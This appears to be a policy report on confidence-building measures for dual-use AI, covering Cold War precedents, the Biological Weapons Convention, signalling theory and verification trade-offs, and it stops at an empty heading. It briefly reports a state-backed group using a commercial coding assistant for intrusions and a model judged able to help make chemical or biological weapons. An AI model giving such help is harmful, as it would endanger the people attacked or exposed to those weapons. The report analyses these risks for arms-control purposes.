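# Confidence-building measures on dual-use AI: how a state can show that it is not weaponising the technology

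## What are confidence-building measures, and why are they proposed for AI?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step states take to reduce mistrust, either by sharing information about their forces or technology or by restraining their own conduct. Most are voluntary or politically binding, so a state that breaks one does not break the law. Governments have used such measures since the Cold War for troops, missiles, biological research, satellites and computer networks. In recent years, researchers and some governments have proposed them for artificial intelligence (AI), where a state may fear that a rival is turning a civilian technology into weapons but cannot easily check.

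Romansky (2025) points out in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* that confidence-building measures have no universally accepted definition. In an early definition from 1983, Johan Jørgen Holst wrote of "belief in the trustworthiness of the announced intentions of other states". His focus on intentions is useful because a state can usually count its neighbour's tanks by satellite, but it is harder to see what the tanks are for.

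Many CBMs are declarations, in which a state reports on its own facilities, programmes or activities in an agreed form. Specialists assess a declaration for correctness, meaning that everything in it is true, and completeness, meaning that it includes everything the state should have declared. A declaration can be correct but incomplete if, for example, it leaves out an important laboratory.

CBMs differ from arms control, verification and export control. Arms control sets limits. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for example, limited NATO and the Warsaw Pact to 20,000 battle tanks each. Verification means gathering and judging independent evidence on whether a state's declaration is correct and complete. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do this when they measure the nuclear material at a plant and compare the result with the plant's accounts. Export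 control keeps equipment and materials from weapon-makers. The members of the Australia Group coordinate their export licences for this purpose, and *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the group among the supports of the ban on biological weapons. A CBM on its own does none of this, so a state that tells its neighbour it has 300 tanks may keep them all, and the neighbour has only its word for the number.

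Writers do not always distinguish confidence-building measures (CBMs) from arms control and verification. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, counts verification among the historical instruments of confidence-building. Romansky describes a typology that puts arms control and verification agreements under "capability-based" CBMs, and hotlines and structured dialogues under "behaviour-based" ones. This broad usage has some historical basis, since several of the best-known CBMs included inspections. But it obscures whether anyone checks compliance with a particular measure, which is the most important fact about it.

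### From the hotline to the Vienna Document

On 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), which created an emergency hotline between the two governments. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020), the hotline was meant to speed up communication and so prevent an accidental nuclear war. The two sides agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988. The agreement gave each government a quick way to ask the other what was going on, but did not oblige either to disclose anything about its weapons.

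Diplomats began using the term "confidence-building measure" at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), according to Puscas (2022) in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. Thirty-five states took part, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe. From across a border, an army gathering for an exercise looks much like an army gathering to invade, so in the CSCE's *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) the states agreed to notify one another at least 21 days before any major manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops. Each notice had to state the purpose of the exercise, the states involved, the type and strength of the forces, the area and the expected dates.

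The obligations were light. States could choose whether to invite observers, and the host decided how many could come and what they could do. A state whose territory extended beyond Europe had to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its frontier with other European participants, which left out most of the Soviet Union.

Later agreements tightened these measures. At Stockholm in 1986, according to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the conference, the participants added annual calendars of exercises, some constraints on military activity, and verification. In 1990 they adopted the first Vienna Document, and they have revised it several times since. It remains the most complete set of CBMs that any group of rival states has agreed on, and it contains the four kinds of measure found in almost every later proposal.

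| Kind of measure | What states do under the Vienna Document |
|---|---|
| Information exchange | Each December they hand over data on the organisation, manpower and major weapons of their forces; they also share defence plans and budgets |
| Notification | They give at least 42 days' notice of exercises with 9,000 troops or more |
| Observation | They invite observers from all other participants to exercises with 13,000 troops or more |
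| Constraint | They hold no more than one exercise above 40,000 troops in any three calendar years |

OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency* describes the yearly exchange, and the thresholds come from the current edition, OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011). The Helsinki measures were modest, but they have grown since. The notice period has doubled, the threshold for notification has fallen by almost two thirds, and the optional invitation has become a duty. The 2011 edition also has procedures for explaining hazardous incidents and for demonstrating new types of major weapons to the other participants.

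The Vienna Document did not prevent the war in Ukraine. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's procedure for questioning unusual military activity to ask Russia about the forces on their border. Russia did not answer, and invaded that month. On 16 January 2023 the head of the Russian delegation in Vienna, Konstantin Gavrilov, gave notice that Moscow would not supply its yearly information on its armed forces, the news site Mamul.am reported. It seems fairer to see this as a limited failure than a complete one. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that one purpose of such measures is to let states detect inconsistencies in one another's behaviour, and Russia's refusal to answer a question it had promised to answer was such an inconsistency. The procedure could produce a warning but had no means of making Russia stop.

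### The Biological Weapons Convention

The closest existing parallel to a declaration about AI comes from biology, where the same laboratory, microbe and staff can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, bans the development, production, acquisition, transfer and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans their use in war. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, counts 189 parties as of December 2025. SIPRI gives 190, but the United Nations' *Report on universalization activities* counted 187 in 2024, and SIPRI names only two accessions for 2025, Comoros and Kiribati, which makes 189. The Convention has no verification system, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a working group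 of its parties in a message on 7 December 2026, reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Instead, the parties have a yearly set of declaration forms, which they call confidence-building measures and which nobody checks.

### How developers make and run an AI model

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called model weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Their values are set automatically during training, when the developer runs a huge body of text, code or other data through thousands of specialised chips wired together in a data centre. The program makes a prediction, such as the next word in a sentence, computes how far off it was, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After weeks or months of this,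 over trillions of words, the model predicts well enough to write, translate and program. Further training rewards it for completing tasks, following instructions and refusing certain requests. The processing power all this uses is usually called compute.

Using the finished model takes far fewer resources than training it. The weights fit on a few disks. An operator loads a copy onto a small group of chips, sends a request, and gets an answer in seconds. In deployment, the operator puts the model to work, perhaps behind a public website or inside a company's own software or a military planning system. The operator may also connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run the model or train it further on their own choice of data, for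 a small fraction of the original training cost.

Dual-use technologies can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes, and AI does so to an unusual degree. A centrifuge plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but an inspector can measure how enriched the uranium is. An AI model may draft contracts and sort surveillance images with the same weights on the same chips. The only visible signs of a specialised military version may be some extra training data and different instructions.

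Private companies lead the development of AI, and Romansky observes that this makes it harder to judge how advanced any state is. Armed forces buy a great deal of dual-use AI, and even a system that a military built in-house would rest on the same techniques. A government making an honest declaration about AI would therefore have to collect much of the information from firms, some of which sell to both hospitals and armies. Model weights are also harder to account for than tanks, because a model in a declared data centre may have a perfect copy running in an undeclared one.

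Two events from late 2025 illustrate what is at stake. In November, the American AI company Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding assistant, an ordinary commercial product, in attempts to break into about thirty organisations. A few attempts succeeded, and the AI did most of the work. Two months earlier, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University had reported that AI models had generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. Such viruses are harmless to people and may one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The worry is that others could use the same ability to cause harm, and Guterres told the Convention's parties that AI and biotechnology are making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons.

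### Why AI, and to what end

The first argument for CBMs on AI is that the alternatives are weak. Puscas regards a blanket ban on AI technologies as neither feasible nor realistic. Romansky describes talks on military AI that have stalled because "AI" is a broad and shifting label, armed forces keep their systems secret, and some states will not accept limits that their rivals do not. States can more easily accept a measure that requires them only to share information and lets them keep their existing capabilities. Such measures have recent precedents in fields that raise similar problems. In 2013 a UN expert group agreed on voluntary measures for activities in outer space, and between 2013 and 2016 the OSCE states adopted sixteen for cyber security, including exchanges on doctrine and the voluntary reporting of software vulnerabilities.

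Puscas acknowledges that states may implement such measures selectively, use them to deceive, or drop them after a change of government, and that the measures cannot replace binding treaties. Miotto adds that AI poses its own difficulty, because a state is unlikely to reveal the flaws of its military software to its adversaries, and it is uncertain whether anyone can test such software well enough to confirm how it will behave. Miotto would therefore start with what lies outside the software: budgets, doctrines, notices of accidents, and demonstrations of AI-equipped vehicles that reveal nothing about the code. This is sensible diplomacy, and the research on cyber measures that Miotto cites supports it. In that research, unfriendly states were more willing to exchange doctrines than to let one another watch exercises, which also suggests that rivals will agree most readily to the measures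 that reveal least.

How much that matters depends on what a measure is for, and proposals for AI tend not to distinguish between two aims. One is to prevent accidents and misperception. Suppose a drone with AI navigation malfunctions and strays into a neighbour's airspace. The neighbour might take it for an attack, and a hotline or an agreed procedure for explaining incidents could prevent escalation. Neither side wants a war over a software fault, so both benefit if the explanation is true and believed. Much of the literature concerns cases like this.

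The other aim is to reassure others about intent. Even when the drone works perfectly, the neighbour wants to know why it is patrolling the border, and Miotto thinks this question may interest the neighbour more than whether the software is any good. The same doubt can arise over a large data centre that its owners describe as civilian. A government would deny building weapons there whether or not it was doing so, and faster communication between capitals would not show whether the denial was true.

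Preventing accidents and reassuring other states overlap in practice, because others are unlikely to believe "that was a malfunction" from a state that nobody trusts. But preventing accidents mainly takes good communication channels and clear procedures, which states have known how to set up since 1963. Reassurance takes either independent evidence or a costly signal, which is an act that would set back a state with hostile plans more than a state without them. This report is mainly about reassurance, since it covers how a state can show that it is not weaponising AI.

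## What makes a promise not to weaponise a technology believable?

A promise not to build a weapon can be believable for two reasons. It may be a costly signal, which a state with hostile plans would be less likely to send, or it may be one that even a hostile state would keep because it expects others to catch and punish it for breaking the promise. Most of the theory behind both comes from work on armies, crises and missiles, and it explains fairly precisely why an unchecked declaration does so little to convince other states.

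### Why peaceful states alarm one another

The difficulty arises even between states that mean no harm. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes how a state that arms to protect itself often makes its neighbours less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. But the same ships could raid a rival's coast and cut off its trade and colonies, so Germany had reason to fear them even if Britain never meant to attack.

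Jervis compares the choice between restraint and arming to Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch the stag, which each of them wants most. But a hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit does better to chase a rabbit himself. Similarly, two states may both prefer mutual restraint and still both arm, because each fears being the only one to hold back.

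Jervis argues that a government that knows its own intentions are peaceful often assumes that others know it too, and so takes their alarm as a sign of guilt. He gives the example of the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, who agreed with a senator in 1949 that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. Jervis adds that no government can bind its successors, so even a true statement of intent may not stay true.

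### Cheap talk

Each government could simply tell the other that it has no hostile plans. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk, because a liar can send it as easily as anyone else. It can still be informative, and Trager, in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's result that it can carry more precise information when the two sides' interests are closer. Two governments that both want to avoid an accidental war can therefore believe much of what they tell each other about a stray drone.

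Adversaries can also learn something from mere statements. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* models a crisis in which a threatened state can stand firm, back down, or do something else, such as mobilise or try to drain its opponent's resources. In that model, statements alone affect what each side believes about the other's intentions. This probably helps threats more than reassurances, because a government that admits to hostile aims invites countermeasures, which is a reason to believe it, and a denial carries no such risk.

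Andrew Kydd, who applied signalling theory to trust between states, concluded that a reassuring gesture must give up enough that a state planning to exploit its neighbour would be unwilling to make it, yet be safe enough that a peaceful state would take the risk. One of his examples is Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A leader preparing to attack Western Europe would have been unlikely to make such a cut.

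### How much a declaration should change a neighbour's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, offers a way to quantify this. The figures in this example and the next are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose a neighbour thinks a state is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile. Peaceful states file a declaration 90% of the time, because a few are short of staff or miss the deadline. Hostile states file 80% of the time, because filing takes little effort and not filing looks bad. Out of 100 peaceful and 100 hostile states, 90 peaceful and 80 hostile ones will file. The probability that a given declaration came from a peaceful state is therefore 90 / (90 + 80), or about 0.53, barely above the neighbour's prior of 0.5.

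Now suppose that inspectors check the declarations, and that most hostile states would rather stay silent than risk a public lie. If only 20% of them file, belief in a state that files rises to 90 / (90 + 20), or about 0.82. Belief rises because hostile states are less willing to file, even if the form is the same in both cases.

Even if every peaceful state filed, an unchecked declaration would raise belief that a state is peaceful only from 0.5 to 0.56. Failing to file can change belief much more. In the unchecked case, 10 peaceful states and 20 hostile ones fail to file, so belief that a silent state is peaceful drops from 0.5 to 0.33. A neighbour that starts with a belief of only 0.2 will reach only about 0.53 even after a checked declaration. Filing every year adds little, because a hostile state that filed once will probably file again.

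Whether 0.82 is enough depends on what the neighbour stands to lose. If mutual restraint would leave it 1 unit better off than arming anyway, and holding back while the other state secretly arms would leave it 4 units worse off, it should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure of the other state's restraint. At 80%, the expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4). The checked declaration is just above that threshold. If deception would leave the neighbour only 1 unit worse off, the threshold falls to 50%, and even the unchecked declaration is enough. Jervis likewise argues that states find it easier to trust others when they can withstand being cheated. He adds that dividing a large bargain into small steps limits what either side can lose at each one. Unchecked measures are therefore most useful where a state could survive a mistake, which makes them least useful for the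 weapons that states fear most.

### Making a lie unprofitable

Checks can also restrain a state with plainly bad intentions. Let B be what the state gains from a false declaration, such as time to build the weapon undisturbed. Let L be what it loses if others expose the lie, through sanctions, disgrace or other states arming in response. If p is the chance of exposure, the state can expect to gain from lying only if B is greater than p × L.

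If B = 10 and L = 40, lying stops being worthwhile once p reaches 0.25. A single inspection with a 0.1 chance of detecting the violation falls well short of that. The probability that three independent inspections of this kind all miss it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so together they have about a 0.27 chance of detecting it, which is just enough.

The visits must be independent, however. If the hidden laboratory is missing from the declaration and inspectors may visit only declared sites, the third visit will miss it just as the first did. Repeated visits are therefore much better at testing whether a declaration is correct than whether it is complete.

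Other states must also be willing to impose the loss when they expose a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that the United States keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped (NIPP, 2026). That is too sweeping, since the United States left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 over a missile it judged illegal, though it had first publicly accused Moscow five years earlier. If a violator expects others to act on only half of the cases they expose, L in effect falls from 40 to 20 and p must reach 0.5, which takes seven visits instead of three.

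### Four ways to attach a cost to a promise

A state that cannot or will not accept inspectors may instead try to make its promise costly. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two methods. Leaders can tie their hands with a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning, a penalty known as an audience cost. Or they can sink costs by spending money up front that they will not get back whatever happens, for example on mobilising troops.

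In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they tie their hands or sink costs. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the logic ruling out bluffing does not seem to apply in every real crisis. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers a possible reason. Mobilising troops costs money and also improves the odds of winning, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. Bluffing becomes possible when a model includes both effects.

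In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's distinction combines two questions: whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. That allows four combinations, of which Fearon had covered two. Quek named the others instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs now but can recover by keeping its word.

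*Decoding Intentions*, published in 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four to AI. The examples in the table come from it.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does afterwards | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
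| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now, but its later actions can offset them | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret, help in drafting AI investment standards, alternative designs for AI-enabled systems |

CSET develops the idea in three case studies, on military AI and autonomy, government support for "democratic AI", and how companies release large language models. The third discusses Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. CSET treats the delay as an instalment cost, since Anthropic gave up future income to show that it would not rush. In the case of democratic AI, the United States shows commitment to human rights and privacy by tying AI to them, but it may also alienate partners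 who do not share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy.

The typology is a helpful inventory, but an expensive act does not necessarily reveal a state's intentions. By the test in the Bayes example, the expense has to deter hostile states more than peaceful ones, and a licensing system for algorithms costs both about the same. Tools that account for chip use are more promising, but mainly because of the information they could give other states, which CSET's label of "instalment cost" rather obscures. A government with a secret weapons programme could easily afford to install these tools, but accurate data from them could expose the programme.

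Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, press this objection furthest. They imagine that the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival, and ask how it could convince them that it would not do so. Sunk costs would be poor evidence, because a peaceful America and an aggressive one would both want to avoid a preventive attack during development. The aggressive one would have more to gain from avoiding it, so it would pay any sum that a peaceful America would. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. In a crisis, by contrast, spending money can reveal resolve, because a state unwilling to fight has less reason to spend it.

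Tying hands is not much better in this scenario. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to profit, and a state that dominated the others would have less reason to fear angering them. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising. The United States could, for example, place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its commitment. But the assets would have to be worth more than the gains from breaking it, and those gains might be enormous. Governments also have little experience with such arrangements.

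Two features of AI make such a promise harder to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that the government that gains this power may have different goals from the one that made the promise. This is a new form of Jervis's worry about successors.

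This is a deliberately extreme case, and Patell and Guest point out that real conditions would probably be less demanding. Rivals would not be sure that such an advantage was possible, or that the United States would get it or abuse it, so a modest increase in their confidence might be enough to prevent a war. A narrower promise should be easier still to make credible. If a state promises only that it will not use AI to design pathogens, it would gain less by cheating than it would from world domination, so ordinary penalties are more likely to outweigh the gain.

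However, small gestures may achieve nothing. Quek tested the four kinds of cost in controlled experiments. With sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility rose only when the cost was high. With reducible costs, even a low cost made the signal more credible. Governments may not respond as the participants did, but the result suggests that a policy document and a small testing budget may not be enough to reassure a state's rivals.

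### When proof of compliance gives away too much

If promises and gestures are such weak evidence, the natural alternative is to let the other side inspect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why states seldom do this.

Arms are expensive, and two rivals could often settle their disputes on the same terms without buying them, so an agreement to hold back would leave both better off. The usual explanation for the lack of such agreements is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state can always open its territory to inspectors. With enough access, the other side would detect cheating at once, and neither would need to trust the other's intentions. States must therefore have some reason for not wanting to open up.

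Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, an agreement can deter secret arming only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects the work if it has not yet succeeded. S is the value of sparing both sides an arms race or a war through the agreement. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than if the other side caught and punished it, and k is the cost of the secret work. The left side is the most that the cheating state can expect to lose, since the benefits of the agreement end either when others detect the work or when the finished weapon appears. The right side is the temptation to cheat. This comparison is a fuller version of the one between B and p × L.

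Suppose, again with invented numbers, that S = 20, G = 60, k = 1 and λ = 0.1. Monitoring must then detect at least 17% of attempts. If the weapon becomes easier to build and λ increases to 0.2, the minimum rises to 44%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies can meet it, states need no inspections. Satellites and spies are less likely to meet it when the technology is dual-use, so Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power.

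When satellites and spies are not enough, inspectors are needed, but they also see things unrelated to compliance. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how best to attack it. The inspected state can safely allow access only up to the point where the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this upper limit the security requirement. If it is lower than the transparency requirement, any access that would reassure the inspecting state would endanger the inspected one, and the two go without an agreement that both wanted. The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

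How severe the trade-off is depends on what inspectors have to look at and what else is in the building. Checking a ban on producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium involves a small number of large plants, whereas checking a ban on turning the material into bombs might require visits to many military bases, where the work is quick, small in scale and easy to pass off as tests of ordinary explosives. Inspections also pose less of a security risk where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on the country. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that monitoring AI training would run into the same trade-off, although an AI data centre run by a private company might seem a fairly easy case by these standards.

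### Three tests of the argument

Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in three periods of history. The most striking is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him.

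The United States was meanwhile trying to help Saddam's domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior Americans repeated Acheson's mistake by taking the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide, and this contributed to a war.

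Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Spies and reporters could follow a battleship through years of construction in an open dockyard. Limits on aircraft were harder to check, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have helped, as they had in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, but Britain did not want anyone to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that if France learned of the shortages, it would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

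The third test is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which shows how the trade-off can ease. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept the proposal themselves, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the Americans proposed much narrower access, using a sensor at one missile factory that could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the details of the others. The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals were using secrecy mostly to cover up waste and incompetence. Both governments accepted that some violations might go undetected.

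These cases are strong evidence that the trade-off is real, because officials on several sides described it in private at the time, when they had no theory to defend. It is less certain how much the trade-off explains. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for about 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, but this figure counts all spending in periods when the trade-off arose, whether or not the trade-off caused it. In the INF case, it is also hard to separate the effect of a new view of the risks of inspection from that of a new Soviet leader who wanted an agreement and was willing to overrule his generals.

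### Ways around the trade-off, and doubts about it

Some critics believe that politics comes first. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that one must ask whether adversaries are willing to negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce an agreement. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, writes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been domestic and international politics, and expects the same for AI. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents of arms control are so effective only because the trade-off rules out inspections thorough enough to satisfy them. Both views are probably partly right. The INF Treaty would not have happened without Gorbachev, however good the sensors, but he would have found it much harder to accept inspectors who could go anywhere.

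Other scholars have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman answer that inspectors could have covered the whole country, and that the Iraq Survey Group later did so at modest cost. But the group worked under an American occupation after the regime had fallen, so its work shows that thorough inspection was technically possible, not that any sitting government would have agreed to it.

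The most practical response is to design inspections that reveal less. The INF sensor did this, and so does managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Coe and Vaynman also consider a third party that could see everything and report only whether the state had complied. This removes the trade-off in principle, but both sides must trust the inspectors to report violations fairly and keep everything else secret. Given the history of the UN inspectors in Iraq, states have good reason to worry that some inspectors might be spies.

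Better sensors, such as those on satellites, can also help by letting states monitor one another without permission. More drastically, states could restrict the civilian technology along with the military one, so that inspectors would not have to tell the two apart. For example, the interwar powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles. Coe and Vaynman mention this idea mainly to point out how much it would have cost the civilian economy, and a ban on all advanced AI would face the same objection.

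However, an agreement does not need perfect transparency. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman think access to the bases could have shown the United States what to target, and that Iran might have refused any deal that required such access.

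Declarations are the mildest form of openness. They expose far less than a visit does, though they still carry some risk because a careful reader may infer things the state left out. They also do little to raise the chance of catching a cheat unless someone can compare them with evidence that the state did not supply.

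## What would it mean for an AI system not to be weaponised?

Other states need to know what a declaration rules out before they can check it against evidence. A government that says it has not weaponised an AI system could mean at least four things: that it has no hostile purpose for the system, that the system cannot cause the harm in question, that its armed forces have not built the system into their work, or that nobody has used it to attack anyone. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and an observer would need different evidence to test each one.

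| Claim | Thing observed | What an observer would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| No hostile purpose | The organisation that develops or holds the system | Orders, budgets, contracts and research plans that fit the stated purpose, and none that fit a hostile one |
| No hostile capability | The model | Tests in which it fails at a named harmful task, even when skilled people try hard to make it succeed |
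| No military integration | Military networks, and the data centres that serve them | Which models run there, what data they receive, and which weapons or staff receive their output |
| No hostile use | The operation | Records of requests and results, or traces that a victim has collected |

International law already separates some of these claims. As Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991) point out in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, the Geneva Protocol bans using biological and chemical weapons but not possessing them. A state could therefore keep a stockpile for decades without violating it.

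With AI, it is easier for a denial of hostile purpose to be true while a denial of dangerous capability or hostile use is false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model called Claude Mythos 5.1, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, though Anthropic did not build it for that. A government with such a model could truthfully deny any hostile purpose, but not the capability. In the break-ins that Anthropic reported in November 2025, attackers used a model whose maker had no hostile purpose.

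Military integration is the simplest claim to define. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, count as military any AI system that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. Helpfully, this definition doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. But it includes an army's payroll software and excludes a civilian intelligence agency's hacking tool, so it is a poor guide to what a neighbouring state should fear.

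A data centre is the easiest of these things to find and probably the least informative, since its size shows only roughly how much computing its owner can do.

### The general purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention deals with a similar difficulty by making purpose the test. Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, a state may hold biological agents and toxins only for preventing disease, protecting people or other peaceful purposes, and only in types and quantities that fit those purposes. A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine. If it kept several hundred kilograms of the same bacteria and had no vaccine programme, it would be in breach.

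This wording has kept the ban current for half a century. A list of forbidden microbes would have needed amending with each advance in genetic engineering, and states would have argued over every entry. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) notes that the criterion already covers undiscovered pathogens, so it would also cover a new virus designed by an AI model. The criterion also protects peaceful science, because a vaccine maker does not have to give up a dangerous microbe just because someone else could misuse it.

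The drawback is that compliance depends on purpose, which nobody can observe directly. An inspector can measure the volume of a fermenter but has to infer its purpose from the quantities, the equipment, the secrecy and whether the work makes sense for its stated aim. The inference is hardest when a state studies dangerous agents to defend against them. According to CBW Events, diplomats rarely mention the criterion, although analysts widely regard it as the key to understanding compliance and how states might verify it.

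Judging items by design instead of purpose does not avoid the problem. The Convention also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes, and one party reserved the right to decide for itself what that covered. The United States objected, arguing that the ban applied to items whose design showed either that they could have no other use or that their makers intended them to be capable of the prohibited use. According to an overview of the Convention from the International Committee of the Red Cross, few items would meet this test. An agricultural sprayer, for example, would not.

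### Applying the criterion to AI

Part of the idea applies well to AI. A promise not to use AI to design pathogens would remain meaningful however developers built their models, while a compute threshold could become obsolete as training grew more efficient. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes a similar case from the law of war, which requires states to review whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon or method of warfare. It argues that governments should regulate AI by intended use and foreseeable effects, because rules based on hardware may burden harmless systems and miss weaponised ones. But this advice has the same weakness as the Convention, because outsiders cannot verify intentions, even if they can, at least in principle, count chips.

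The analogy with the Biological Weapons Convention fails first because no treaty bans military AI as such. Every party to the Convention has renounced biological weapons, so evidence that a laboratory is making one is enough to establish a violation. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) judged that an absolute ban on military applications of AI was probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available. A rule that allows AI only for permitted purposes would restrict little when most military purposes are permitted.

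A state therefore has to name the use it is ruling out. The protocol on blinding lasers is a good model. It bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", and so does not stop armies from using lasers to measure distances. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, quotes this protocol as a precedent, but its own parties would promise not to develop superintelligence by any means, and therefore for any purpose. Inspectors would not have to judge anyone's motives, but states would have to give up the civilian benefits as well.

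For present-day AI, a state might usefully claim that it will not use AI to make a pathogen more contagious, or that no AI system can launch its nuclear weapons without a human decision. These claims are much narrower than "we have not weaponised AI", and another state can at least work out what would count as breaking them.

Quantities are also less informative for AI than for microbes. A vaccine laboratory has no use for a tonne of anthrax, but one copy of a model may be enough for a hostile project, and further copies cost almost nothing. A large amount of compute may only mean that a model has many customers. The type of model is a little more informative, since one trained to recognise a neighbour's air-defence radars would be hard to explain as a civilian product. But a general-purpose model always has a peaceful justification, so a test based on type will almost never rule it out.

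Finally, a biological culture in a freezer belongs to one programme, and turning it into a weapon takes further work that may leave evidence. An AI model, by contrast, can serve a hospital and an intelligence officer within the same second, and its purpose each time depends on the user. The developer's intentions reveal little about those purposes. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* observes that private developers know their products may have military uses but do not design with those uses in mind. Even a truthful statement from a developer that it never meant to build a weapon would therefore give a neighbouring state little reassurance.

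### Two scales for dual-use technology

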